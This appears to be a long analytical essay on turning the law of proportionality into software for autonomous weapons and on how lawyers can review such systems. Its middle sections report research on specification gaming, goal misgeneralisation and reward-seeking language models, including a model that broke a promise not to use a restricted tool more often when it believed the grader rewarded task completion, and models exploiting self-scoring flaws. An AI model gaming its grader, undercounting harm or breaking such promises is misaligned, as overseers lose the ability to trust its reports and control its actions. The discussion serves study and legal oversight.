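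A better answer, from Elands and colleagues, is to combine the goal function with fixed rules that mark a "red line". They expect this to lower the score somewhat in theory, but think that people would trust the machine more and understand its behaviour sooner. Their example is the rules of engagement, but for a weapon, the ban on attacking civilians and the limit on excessive harm are more important candidates. Aliman and Kester also allow legal rules as constraints on the sum. Gros and colleagues apply a fixed rule first. Their car avoids severe physical harm if it can, and uses the weights only to choose between manoeuvres in the same category of harm. They chose this order because people in a pilot study had put physical harm above everything else.

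Red lines would stop the attack on the market. They would also stop the strike that kills five people for 10 points, provided the software applies explicit legal tests to each attack and not just to the plan. The choice of w still matters. With p at 0.05 and w at 5, A passes the test for excessive harm and outscores B by 80 to 75. The red line against excessive harm doesn't rule out avoidable harm, so the designer has to set w above 6.7 or add a separate test for feasible precautions.

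A commander can also move a red line by changing the scale used to score advantage. With p at 0.03, A fails when its advantage is 100 points but passes if the commander doubles that to 200. A legislature that wants a line commanders can't move has to define it without the advantage score, as a ban on targeting civilians or a ceiling on expected deaths.

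## Checking that the machine pursues the goal as written

Once an army has settled its goal function, its red lines and the scale for advantage, engineers must turn them into a policy. One way is to build a planner, which keeps the goal function in its software and uses it to score every option it considers in flight. The other is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards calculated from the goal function. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. After training, the network no longer uses the goal function and follows whatever patterns of behavior the rewards reinforced.

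Those habits can fall short even when the formula ranks the right behaviour first. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes simple agents that were rewarded for satisfying built-in needs and could also reset those needs with little penalty. Solving their task would still have earned the most reward, but the agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task. The researchers then used a computer to search over twelve settings of the reward for a version that served the task better. When they retrained agents on the winning version and made a reset available with no penalty, those agents did worse than agents rewarded only for the task. The search had been run without a reset, so it had not selected for a reward that could withstand one.

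An autonomous aircraft could depart from its written goal in three ways. The formula may leave out something the law protects, the machine may favour options because it has misjudged them, or training may produce a different aim that earned the same reward. Rewriting the formula helps only with the first.

### When the formula leaves something out

Specification gaming occurs when a machine scores well on its written goal in a way its designers didn't want. Suppose a formula counts only the deaths on the day of an attack, and the aircraft has 50 ways to attack an objective. In 49 of them, one person dies at once and nobody dies later. The last one cuts off a hospital's electricity. Nobody dies that day, but ten patients die over the following weeks. An officer who also forgot about later deaths, and chose at random because all 50 seemed equally good, would pick the last one 2 per cent of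 the time. A machine that minimises the counted deaths picks it every time. The more options a machine can search, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because the formula leaves something out.

A formula can also count the wrong thing. Suppose it subtracts 20 points for each expected death among the civilians that the aircraft's cameras detect. Option B would kill one person on average whether the aircraft attacks at noon or at dusk, but at dusk the cameras detect only half the people in the street. B scores 60 at noon and 70 at dusk, so the aircraft waits until dusk. A human attacker who did this deliberately would fail the *Galić* test of making reasonable use of information. Designers can remove this incentive in a simulator by calculating the reward from the number of simulated people actually present, but nobody has that number in combat.

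Language models find loopholes of this kind too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four "vulnerability games", whose flaws involved rules that applied only in some contexts, proxy metrics, rewards the model could tamper with, and scores the model gave itself. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. The self-scoring game is closest to a weapon's situation. If an aircraft estimates the casualties of its own strikes and engineers use those estimates to train the next version, the training rewards undercounting.

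Lawyers can find some omissions, such as injuries, by comparing the formula with the treaty. Printing the planner's highest-scoring plans before deployment also helps, because plans that exploit an omission tend to be among them.

### When the best-looking option is an overestimate

A complete formula can still approve unlawful attacks if the machine picks the best of many uncertain estimates. Suppose ten options each have a true advantage of 50 points and 3 expected deaths. With p at 0.05, all ten fail, because their ratio of deaths to advantage is 0.06. But the software has only estimates of the advantage, which are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 points. The machine picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 65 points. At 65 points, the apparent ratio is 0.046, so the attack passes.

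*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common among the options, but an overestimated option is more likely to come first. In a 2026 piece also titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with a reader that this resembles the "winner's curse" in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

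Gelman adds that the curse means a naive estimate of the value of the optimiser's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. The error does no harm if somebody must pick one of the ten options, since they are equally good. But in a proportionality test the software compares the inflated score with a fixed limit, so it can approve an attack when the lawful choice was to attack none of them.

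An option with 3 expected deaths passes if its estimated advantage reaches 60 points. For a single option, the chance of this error is about 16 per cent, but it rises quickly with the number of options:

| Options compared | Average of the highest estimate | Apparent ratio | Chance that at least one wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.060 | 16% |
| 3 | 58 | 0.051 | 40% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.046 | 82% |
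| 30 | 70 | 0.043 | 99% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all ten estimates came from the same outdated file, they would probably all be too high or all be too low. Choosing among them would then add little bias, though the shared error would remain.

The bias is also smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options, which can be converted to the scale used here. If the options have equal true values, the winner's estimate is on average 8.5 points too high. The average excess falls to 5.4 points if neighbouring options are 10 points apart, and to 0.7 if they are 30 points apart. The original paper gave 2.2 instead of 5.4 because of an error in its simulation.

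Choosing among options A, B and C would add little bias because their estimates are far apart. But each option may already have been chosen from an earlier set. If B's 80 points is the highest estimate among 30 equally good release points, and the estimates err by the same 10 points, the true figure is probably nearer 60.

Estimates of harm have the same problem in the other direction. Suppose the software correctly estimates the advantage of all ten options at 50 points. Each option has 3 expected deaths, but the software's estimates of that number have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5 deaths, half the true number, and that attack will appear to have a ratio of 0.03.

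Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using what is known about such options in general. In its simplest form, the adjustment moves every estimate towards the average:

adjusted estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of the true values ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the true advantages of comparable targets average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 10, then k is 0.5. An estimate of 65 becomes 57.5, the ratio becomes 0.052, and the attack fails. If the true advantages have a standard deviation of 20 instead, k is 0.8, the estimate becomes 62, and the attack passes. This is reasonable because when targets differ that much, a high estimate is more likely to reflect a valuable target than an overestimate. In the original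 example the true values don't differ at all, so k is zero, all ten estimates become 50 points, and all ten options fail.

The adjustment can also change which option comes first. Suppose a building seen briefly through cloud scores 70 points with an error of 20, while a well-observed building scores 65 with an error of 5. If true values vary by 10 points around 50, the first estimate drops to 54 and the second to 62.

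Somebody still has to choose the average. An army could use assessments of past strikes on similar targets, but if staff exaggerated what those strikes achieved, the average will be too high. The method also undervalues exceptional targets, so the machine will sometimes hold fire when it could lawfully attack. When applied to harm, the method can put civilians at greater risk by lowering high estimates. If the average is 3 deaths and k is 0.5, an estimate of 9 falls to 6. A cautious designer might apply the adjustment to harm only when it raises the estimate.

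Gelman and two colleagues studied another remedy, the parametric bootstrap. The software treats its estimates as the true values, adds random errors, picks the option with the highest resulting score and records how far that score exceeds the option's assumed value. It repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess from the original winner's score. In the ten-option example it would subtract too little, because the estimates are more spread out than the true values and the bias is smaller when options differ more.

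A designer could also take the final scoring away from the optimiser. The optimiser picks the most promising option, and then a second program or a human analyst makes a new estimate of its advantage. If the second estimate's errors are independent of the first's, and it alone decides whether the attack passes, the chance of wrongly approving one of the ten falls from 82 to 16 per cent. But a second scorer that uses the same images and database may repeat the first one's errors. The improvement also disappears if the optimiser can submit the other nine options after a rejection, because each new estimate is another chance for error.

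### When training produces a different aim

A trained network can earn full reward without pursuing the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run right, which earned the same reward as seeking the coin until the researchers moved the coin.

Suppose that civilians in the simulator used to train an aircraft's network are always in or near buildings. A network that avoids killing civilians and a network that avoids buildings would make the same choices and earn the same reward in every simulated mission, so collecting more missions from that simulator wouldn't reveal which aim the network had learned. The two networks would choose differently if refugees were camped in an open field.

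Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in more than 100 different sequences of tasks and found that salient features drove their behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments. If this holds for aircraft, a designer should worry most about conspicuous stand-ins for civilians, such as houses, which are much easier to see from the air than people.

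An army can keep selecting machines after training by copying the versions it likes and discarding the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this for agents that choose between two objectives, where all the copies in a generation face the same conditions. Suppose only rewarded copies survive, and reviewers reward firing in 70 per cent of generations and holding fire in the other 30, in situations that look identical to the machine. A line that always fires is rewarded most often, but it dies out the first time reviewers reward holding fire. The line that grows fastest fires 70 per cent of the time, at random. No army copies and discards its weapons this strictly, but the example shows how selection on behaviour could favour a legally indefensible policy that nobody wrote.

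### Models that aim at the grader's approval

A network advanced enough to represent its own training could learn to aim at the reward itself. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and call the process that scores a model's outputs the grader. The recent studies of reward-seeking concern language models, not weapons.

A reward-seeking model and one that wants what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one behaviour and that some other party, such as the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned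 the reverse. If each copy does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. The researchers used documents because models can recognise a statement of these preferences in a prompt as a test.

They applied this method to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The results show how often it broke the promise:

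| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model also broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. Someone who tested the models only in that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

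The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among the other parties changed little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. Another version, trained to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a much smaller change in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

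Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) independently repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RL doesn't produce reward-seeking in every model.

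RL could make such a habit common even if it starts out rare. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1 per cent of its attempts, and these succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the others. If each round of training weights the two approaches by their success rates, the odds of reasoning about the grader rise by a third per round. After 16 rounds, the model does it in about half its attempts.

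*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures and checks it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose engineers have enough computing for 1,000 training attempts. If they spread the attempts over 10 kinds of mission, the model gets 100 attempts to learn the right habits for each kind, but if they spread them over 100 kinds, it gets only 10. Guessing what the grader will reward is useful in every mission, so the model can practise it 1,000 times either way.

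An earlier model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar result under strong assumptions, such as that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. Its author warned against taking the details too seriously. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking spreads only if it gives better results from the start or improves faster with practice.

The percentages come from unreleased versions of a language model that researchers had deliberately misinformed, so they don't estimate how often any weapon would kill unlawfully. A small network that turns camera images into steering commands probably has no representation of a grader, so it can't aim to satisfy one, though it can still learn to avoid buildings instead of people. The risk of reward-seeking is greater if an army builds a targeting system on a large language model and trains it further with reinforcement learning.

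The difficulty of telling aims apart does carry over. If officers rate simulated strikes, a system that avoids excessive harm and one that seeks good ratings may behave identically in every rated exercise. The system that seeks good ratings might choose attacks whose harm the officers are likely to overlook, such as deaths weeks after a power cut. In combat, often nobody can count the dead, and that system's behaviour would then depend on what it predicted the raters would want, or on whether it predicted a rating at all.

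The remedies can also conflict. Training scenarios that put civilians in open fields as well as buildings would stop a network from earning full reward just by avoiding buildings. But if van der Weij and colleagues are right, adding many kinds of mission without adding computing could encourage a more advanced system to seek reward. Engineers should therefore look for reward-seeking at several stages of training, though this risk doesn't justify training weapons on narrow data.

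### How far each kind of policy can be inspected

An investigator can read the goal of an explicit planner. Anyone with the formula can recompute a score, change one weight and see whether the machine would have chosen differently. Trying a few numbers also reveals errors such as the inverted inequality in the Amsterdam model's published proportionality test. If learned models supply the scores, though, only the final comparison can be checked this way. Planning also doesn't protect a machine from overestimates, because a planner searches at the moment of attack and is directly exposed to errors in its current estimates.

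A learned policy does most of its searching during training, so correcting the simulator afterwards won't change the policy unless engineers retrain it. If the simulator underestimated how far a certain bomb throws fragments, for example, the network may have learned to prefer that bomb. Nobody can find that preference by reading the network's millions of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, once hoped to reverse-engineer them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving more immediate safety problems. An army therefore shouldn't plan on getting a complete list of a network's aims.

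Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor that reads a model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model had written nothing about grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which is evidence that the pattern had been influencing its actions. Such methods work best when somebody already suspects what to look for, and a search for grader awareness wouldn't reveal that a network had learned to avoid buildings.

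Language models also write out their reasoning, which is easier to read than internal activity but can mislead. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and that its written reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its final action. Changing one fact and checking whether the decision changes gives stronger evidence, and it works for both planners and learned policies.

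A designer can combine the two approaches, as in the ethical governor, by using explicit tests to screen attacks proposed by a learned network. Even a network with the wrong aim could then carry out only attacks that pass. But if engineers train the network with the tests in place, it will learn from its reward which attacks pass, including those that pass only because the tests rely on wrong estimates. Over millions of simulated missions, it could learn to find such attacks far more reliably than a planner that picks the best of ten. To prevent this, engineers can train the network against one set of estimating software and screen its proposals in flight with another that has different data and different errors.

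## What a lawyer needs to see

Screening software with its own data can stop some of the unlawful attacks that a badly trained network proposes, but only if it applies a lawful rule. Someone, probably a legal adviser, has to judge that rule before the aircraft flies. The adviser may know nothing about neural networks but can assess a trade-off between lives and military gain if somebody sets it out. States already have a procedure for this kind of judgement, because the law requires them to examine new weapons.

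### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The treaty doesn't specify how. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), the ICRC's advice to governments, supplies much of the detail. Reviewers should examine a weapon together with the way the army expects to use it, though they needn't foresee every possible misuse. They should start while the weapon is still a design, and should have the power to order tests. If using the weapon would be unlawful only in some situations, they can approve it with conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures.

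Few states are known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. By 2006, six had given the ICRC their review procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they conducted reviews but did not share their instructions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries, although more than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel, which have not joined, also review weapons, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how thorough they are.

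The aircraft's proportionality software falls within such a review. Buchan explains that sensors and software belong to a weapon system when they are critical to an attack. He would also include programs that only advise people on targets, which he counts as a "means of warfare". The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a program that displays the verdict "not excessive" to a commander, though it would review the same code inside the aircraft.

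### Why proportionality moves into the review

With an ordinary weapon, reviewers leave most of the proportionality judgement to the commander. Whether a bomb is disproportionate depends on where and why someone drops it. Lawand and colleagues say commanders typically apply rules like proportionality case by case in the field. Reviewers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations, and what restrictions that would require. Buchan quotes a condition that other scholars suggested for artillery and mortars, which works because a commander reads it and makes the judgement: soldiers shouldn't fire at targets near civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk of collateral damage.

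The same condition is circular for a machine that applies the rule itself. The aircraft uses its coefficient p to decide whether the advantage outweighs the harm, so an instruction to fire only when it does changes nothing. The coefficient, the scores and the order of the tests are features of the weapon, and weighing harm against advantage is part of its expected use, so the reviewers have to judge the rule. If a commander sets a limit for each target before launch, as Zając proposed, the commander keeps more of the judgement, and the reviewers mainly have to check that the software applies the limit correctly.

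They can't examine every future verdict, but they can examine what produces the verdicts if the engineers give them a suitable file. Suppose the aircraft's software applies these steps in order:

1. Reject any strike with more than 0.05 expected deaths per point of advantage.
2. Reject any strike below the commander's minimum of 50 points.
3. For each objective, use a more harmful weapon only if it adds no more than 0.05 deaths per added point.
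4. Treat objectives within 10 points of the best remaining one as similar, and attack the least harmful of these.

The first step rejects none of the four options, and the second removes C. The third removes A, because the larger munition adds three deaths for 20 points, and 20 points could justify only one death. The aircraft carries out B.

### From treaty words to variables

The file should begin by matching each treaty phrase to a variable, with its unit and meaning:

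| Treaty phrase | Variable | Unit and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "loss of civilian life" | Expected deaths | Average number of deaths within 30 days |
| "injury to civilians" | None | |
| "damage to civilian objects" | None | |
| "military advantage anticipated" | Advantage | Points: 5 per expected square kilometre gained, 2 per expected hour of enemy disruption |
| "excessive" | p | 0.05 expected deaths per point |
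| "feasible precautions" | Weapon limit | 0.05 added deaths per added point |
| "similar military advantage" | Tolerance | 10 points |
| "cancelled or suspended" | Recheck interval | Every 5 seconds until release |

The two rows without a variable may be the most useful, because a lawyer can see from them at once that the software leaves out two of the three kinds of harm in the treaty. It would count a strike that injured 50 people and killed nobody as harmless, and the strike would pass at any value of p. Someone who read only the code could easily miss this, because the code doesn't show which variables are missing.

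The units matter most when a weapon is transferred to another state. Suppose another state buys the aircraft, and its staff score advantage up to 1,000 instead of 100. They give A's objective 1,000 points, so the unchanged p of 0.05 now allows 50 deaths instead of 5. The seller's review was sound only for the seller's scale. Lawand and colleagues insist that a buyer conduct its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer or another state, and buyers have a further reason to do so when the weapon uses an encoded rule.

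The file should also record who set each number, on what authority, and how far anyone else may change it. The entry for p might read "0.05, set by the chief of defence on legal advice, standing directive 12; commanders may lower it but not raise it." The entry for the weapon limit might read "0.05, set by a software engineer, no authority recorded." The engineer probably copied p because no other figure was available, but the two limits concern different legal questions, and nobody with authority has decided the second. Even if lawmakers should set such values, as the TNO researchers proposed, the lawyer first has to find out who set these.

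Dated entries would also help with a danger described in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The organisation fears that protection of civilians will gradually weaken as armies accept limited human judgement and let probabilistic outputs replace the qualitative judgements that the law requires. The entries can't answer the objection that the judgement should be qualitative, but they can reveal one kind of drift, such as a rise in p from 0.03 in March to 0.04 in June and 0.05 by September.

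### Trades and turning points

Few lawyers could say whether 0.05 is too high. They can more easily judge what it permits, so the file should translate the coefficient into trades:

| Expected military gain | Points | Expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of enemy disruption | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10 hours of enemy disruption | 20 | 1 |
| 4 square kilometres | 20 | 1 |
| 10 square kilometres and 25 hours (option A) | 100 | 5 |
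| 2,000 square kilometres | 10,000 | 500 |

A lawyer might accept the second row but be shocked by the last, and could then ask for a ceiling on deaths. The table also shows choices that can't be seen in a single verdict. With the second officer's weights of 2.5 points per square kilometre and 3 per hour, A still scores 100 and may still cause five deaths, but one death now requires 8 square kilometres instead of 4, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of disruption instead of 10 hours.

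The next entry lists how far each figure can move before the aircraft does something else. These are the turning points around option B, changing one thing at a time:

| Figure | Value in the example | Turning point | What the aircraft then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from the larger munition | 4 | 2 or fewer | Uses the larger munition |
| Chance that the smaller munition succeeds | 64% | Below 40% | Uses the larger munition |
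| Advantage of the lesser objective | 20 points | 70 or more | Attacks the lesser objective |
| Coefficient p | 0.05 | Below 0.0125 | Holds fire |
| Commander's minimum | 50 points | Above 80 | Uses the larger munition |

The lawyer can compare each estimate's distance from its turning point with its margin of error. If staff know the smaller munition's chance of success only to within 30 percentage points, the true figure could be above or below the turning point of 40 per cent, and the choice between one expected death and four depends on a guess.

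### The commander's minimum

A lawyer needs to see the minimum score. As in the Amsterdam model, raising it to 90 points removes B and leaves only the larger munition. The coefficient and the software version stay the same, so a lawyer couldn't explain the change from a file that omits the minimum. Engineers might leave it out of a file on legal compliance because it looks like a purely military preference.

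Even a minimum of 50 points can rule out B, the smaller munition. If bad weather cuts its chance of success from 64 to 39 per cent, B scores just under 49 points, leaving only A. Without a minimum, the aircraft would stay with B until its chance of success fell to 32 per cent.

Reviewers could approve this rule: "If the minimum removes a less harmful way to attack the same objective, the aircraft holds fire unless a named officer has recorded why the weaker strike is not feasible." A lawyer could then challenge a poor reason before launch. Capping the minimum at 80 wouldn't solve the problem, because that figure applies only to these four options.

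The reviewers also can't treat a high minimum as a misuse they needn't foresee, because the designers intended commanders to use this setting.

### Omissions, conditions and records

The file should list what the model leaves out, which way each omission pushes the result, and what the army does about it:

| Left out | Effect | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Harm too low | Staff estimate injuries before launch for any strike within 300 metres of homes |
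| Deaths after 30 days | Harm too low | No attacks on power or water supplies |
| Enemy troops leaving a building | Advantage too high | Authorisation lapses after six hours |
| Decoys | Advantage too high | A person confirms any target seen by only one sensor |

All four omissions make attacks look better than they are, so a designer can't argue that the errors roughly cancel out.

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) describes what can happen when such information doesn't reach the people who use a weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators found that the designers had given too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses. The operators therefore didn't know about weaknesses they could have allowed for.

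A condition of use is helpful only if someone can check whether it holds. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could turn these findings into a checklist for commanders, who would have no way to check a condition like "use only where the system is reliable". Buchan expects stricter conditions if the technical experts can't satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers might then limit the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or refuse approval.

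Strict conditions would be close to current practice. According to the ICRC (2026), armies mostly use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The coefficient hardly matters there. The trade table becomes important when an army wants to loosen those limits.

The last part of the file accumulates during operations. Each time the aircraft considers an attack, the software should record what it compared and why it acted:

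| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Settings | Software 3.1; p 0.05; minimum 50, approved by the mission commander at 09:40 |
| Data | Building's use last checked 9 days ago; street last seen 4 seconds ago |
| Options | A: 100 points, 4 deaths. B: 80, 1. C: 20, 0.1. D: hold fire |
| Excessive harm | A, B and C pass |
| Commander's minimum | Removes C |
| Weapon limit | Removes A: 3 added deaths, 1 allowed |
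| Similar objectives | None |
| Action | B, released at 14:02 |

The record should include the rejected options because the duty to minimise harm concerns attacks the aircraft could have made instead. A record that listed only B could not show whether a less harmful option existed. Kwik and Van Engers note that examining a system afterwards is especially hard if the impact destroys it. Such a weapon has to transmit its record before it strikes, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, the army has to decide whether the weapon may still strike.

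### What may stay opaque

No treaty rule mentions opaque software, but Kwik and Van Engers derive a need for transparency from duties that states already have. Before adopting a weapon, a state must know how reliably it works. Before an attack, the commander must be able to foresee its effects well enough to judge them. After a violation, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and punish anyone responsible for a serious breach. Kwik and Van Engers argue that a state can't fully meet these duties with a system that nobody can interpret to any degree, and that using one could therefore violate the law. They accept that states will have to balance transparency against performance, and they don't demand that a system be completely transparent.

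Testing may not be enough for a weapon, even though doctors can learn from trials that a drug works without knowing why. Buchan argues that when nobody can explain a good test record, the weapon's compliance may owe more to luck than judgement. Luck is an unlikely explanation after a million trials, but the trials cover only the conditions somebody tested. An army that doesn't know what a network responds to can't tell when it has left those conditions. For example, a network that avoids buildings instead of people could pass every trial and still fail outside them.

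Some parts of the aircraft need more explanation than others. Kwik and Van Engers think a commander about to attack needs a reasonable idea of how the weapon will behave in the situation, not a trace of its calculations. Knowing how changes in the inputs affect the outputs would probably be enough. A network that recognises vehicles can therefore stay largely opaque if the file gives its error rates for the approved conditions, because people can check its answers against the facts. The legal tests, their order and the commander's settings should be fully open to inspection. They are short formulas, so this reduces performance only slightly.

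The score for military advantage is the hardest to check. Nobody can confirm after a strike that it was worth 80 points, so there is no error rate. A learned scorer could award points for frightening a city's population, which the law doesn't count as a gain, and still agree with its human annotators on average. Kwik and colleagues keep learned scoring apart from the explicit legal tests, so a lawyer can ask for the scores separately. The file should break them down into ground gained, hours of disruption and so on, and include the annotators' instructions.

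Kwik and Van Engers point out that people may be able to interpret every model in a system without understanding the system as a whole. The commander's minimum is a simple example. A lawyer could understand all four steps and fail to notice that the second sometimes decides the outcome of the third.

Transparency also affects who can be held responsible. Kwik and Van Engers discuss an American case against Coscia, a trader whose algorithm placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court found that he had acted intentionally, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with this function. If he had asked only for a program that maximised profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, proving intent would have been much harder. A commander's signature on a minimum of 90, beside a table showing three more expected deaths, would be similar evidence. This also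 gives commanders a reason to want little in the file, so they shouldn't decide what goes into it.

### Explanations written by a model

An army could ask a language model to explain each strike in ordinary prose. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) cites AI research that treats explanations as dependent on their audience and purpose, and a model could easily write one version for a commander and another for an investigator. But a readable explanation can be false. Suppose an investigator asks why the aircraft used the smaller munition, and the model answers that four deaths would have been excessive. In fact, A passed the test for excessive harm and the weapon limit ruled it out, but the strike is equally consistent with both explanations.

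Because of the error, an investigator who believed the model would expect the aircraft to hold fire in a future strike if it carried only the larger munition. But the aircraft would attack, because A would then have no less harmful alternative.

Kwik and Van Engers say that explanations should be accurate as well as persuasive. To find out which tests ran, the investigator needs the entries the testing software wrote at the time and a way to rerun the same version on the same inputs. Those entries don't prove that a test affected the weapon's release, since the release mechanism might not use the result. Engineers can check this on the ground by changing one result from pass to fail and seeing whether the weapon still releases. A model's summary can guide the investigator through the record, but the record must exist independently of the summary.

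### When a change calls for a new review

Lawand and colleagues call for a new review when an army modifies a weapon, and when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Buchan would limit this to material changes. If software that defends a network gains the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks, it needs another review, but a drone that engineers have made lighter to save fuel doesn't. Australia's guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons from the first idea through their time in service. Buchan doesn't think Article 36 requires continuous review.

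Buchan's examples don't clearly cover mission settings. Raising the minimum from 50 to 90 changes no code, but it quadruples the expected deaths from the attack. A workable test would treat a change as material if it could reverse a verdict that the reviewers relied on. Reviewers could approve a range for each setting to avoid a full review before every mission. Article 82 of the Protocol already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and an adviser could check settings within the approved ranges. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which participants wanted advisers to know the conditions under which reviewers had approved a weapon. Knowing those conditions would help advisers tell whether a change needs a new review or only legal advice on how to use the weapon.

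The reviewers have to examine the ranges together, because testing each setting separately can miss a problem that arises when both change. Suppose they allow a minimum of up to 80 points and let commanders value an hour of disruption at 1.5 to 2 points. If the commander only raises the minimum from 50 to 80, B scores exactly 80 and the aircraft uses the smaller munition. If the commander only lowers the value of an hour from 2 points to 1.5, the aircraft still uses the smaller munition. If the commander makes both changes, A scores 87.5 and B scores 75, which is below the minimum, so the aircraft uses the larger munition.

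Learning in use is harder to accommodate. Lundgren and Wood think weapons that learn in real time and can alter their own programs almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armies must complete before fielding them. A test for material changes can also fail if the changes are small and frequent. Suppose the aircraft may adjust p by 1 per cent after each mission. No single update would look important, but after 100 increases p would be about 0.135, and an objective worth 100 points could justify 13 deaths instead of 5. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one they approved, not with the previous one. Kwik and Van Engers mention freezing the algorithm after development as one sacrifice made for transparency. The army could still collect data from missions, retrain the software on the ground and submit the new version for review.

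Buchan says that a state must also conduct a new review when its international obligations change, and that some states already consider likely future rules to avoid paying for weapons they may soon have to give up. In a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) recommends restricting these weapons to objectives that are military by nature, which would include a warship but not a house that enemy troops have taken over. If a state accepted this rule, an aircraft approved to attack any command post would need a new review, even if its software had not changed.

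### Registers and system cards

Paper records can soon stop matching the system they describe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical remedy, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The army would register each AI system under the name of the legal person responsible for it, and tie the legal review to the registered state of the model. If someone retrained the model without permission, a later check would detect the difference, and the system could lose its authority to act.

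The mission plan would become part of the software. A planner would write an ordinary military order and pair its paragraphs with rules a machine can test. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. A register would record who approved the plan. Separate software would apply the rules before the system acted, even without a radio link, and for each decision would log the version of the rules, the verdict and a digital fingerprint of the input.

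This architecture would provide much of what the file needs on authority, conditions and records. It works best for limits on area, time and type of target, which a machine can check directly. "Excessive" can't become such a rule until someone chooses a coefficient, and the architecture would enforce a p of 0.5 as strictly as one of 0.05. Similarly, the fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered an intelligence record, but an old entry that wrongly lists a school as a military site would still pass.

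The proposal is also some way from use in weapons. Blycha and colleagues illustrate the mission plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone, leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and list empirical validation among their open questions.

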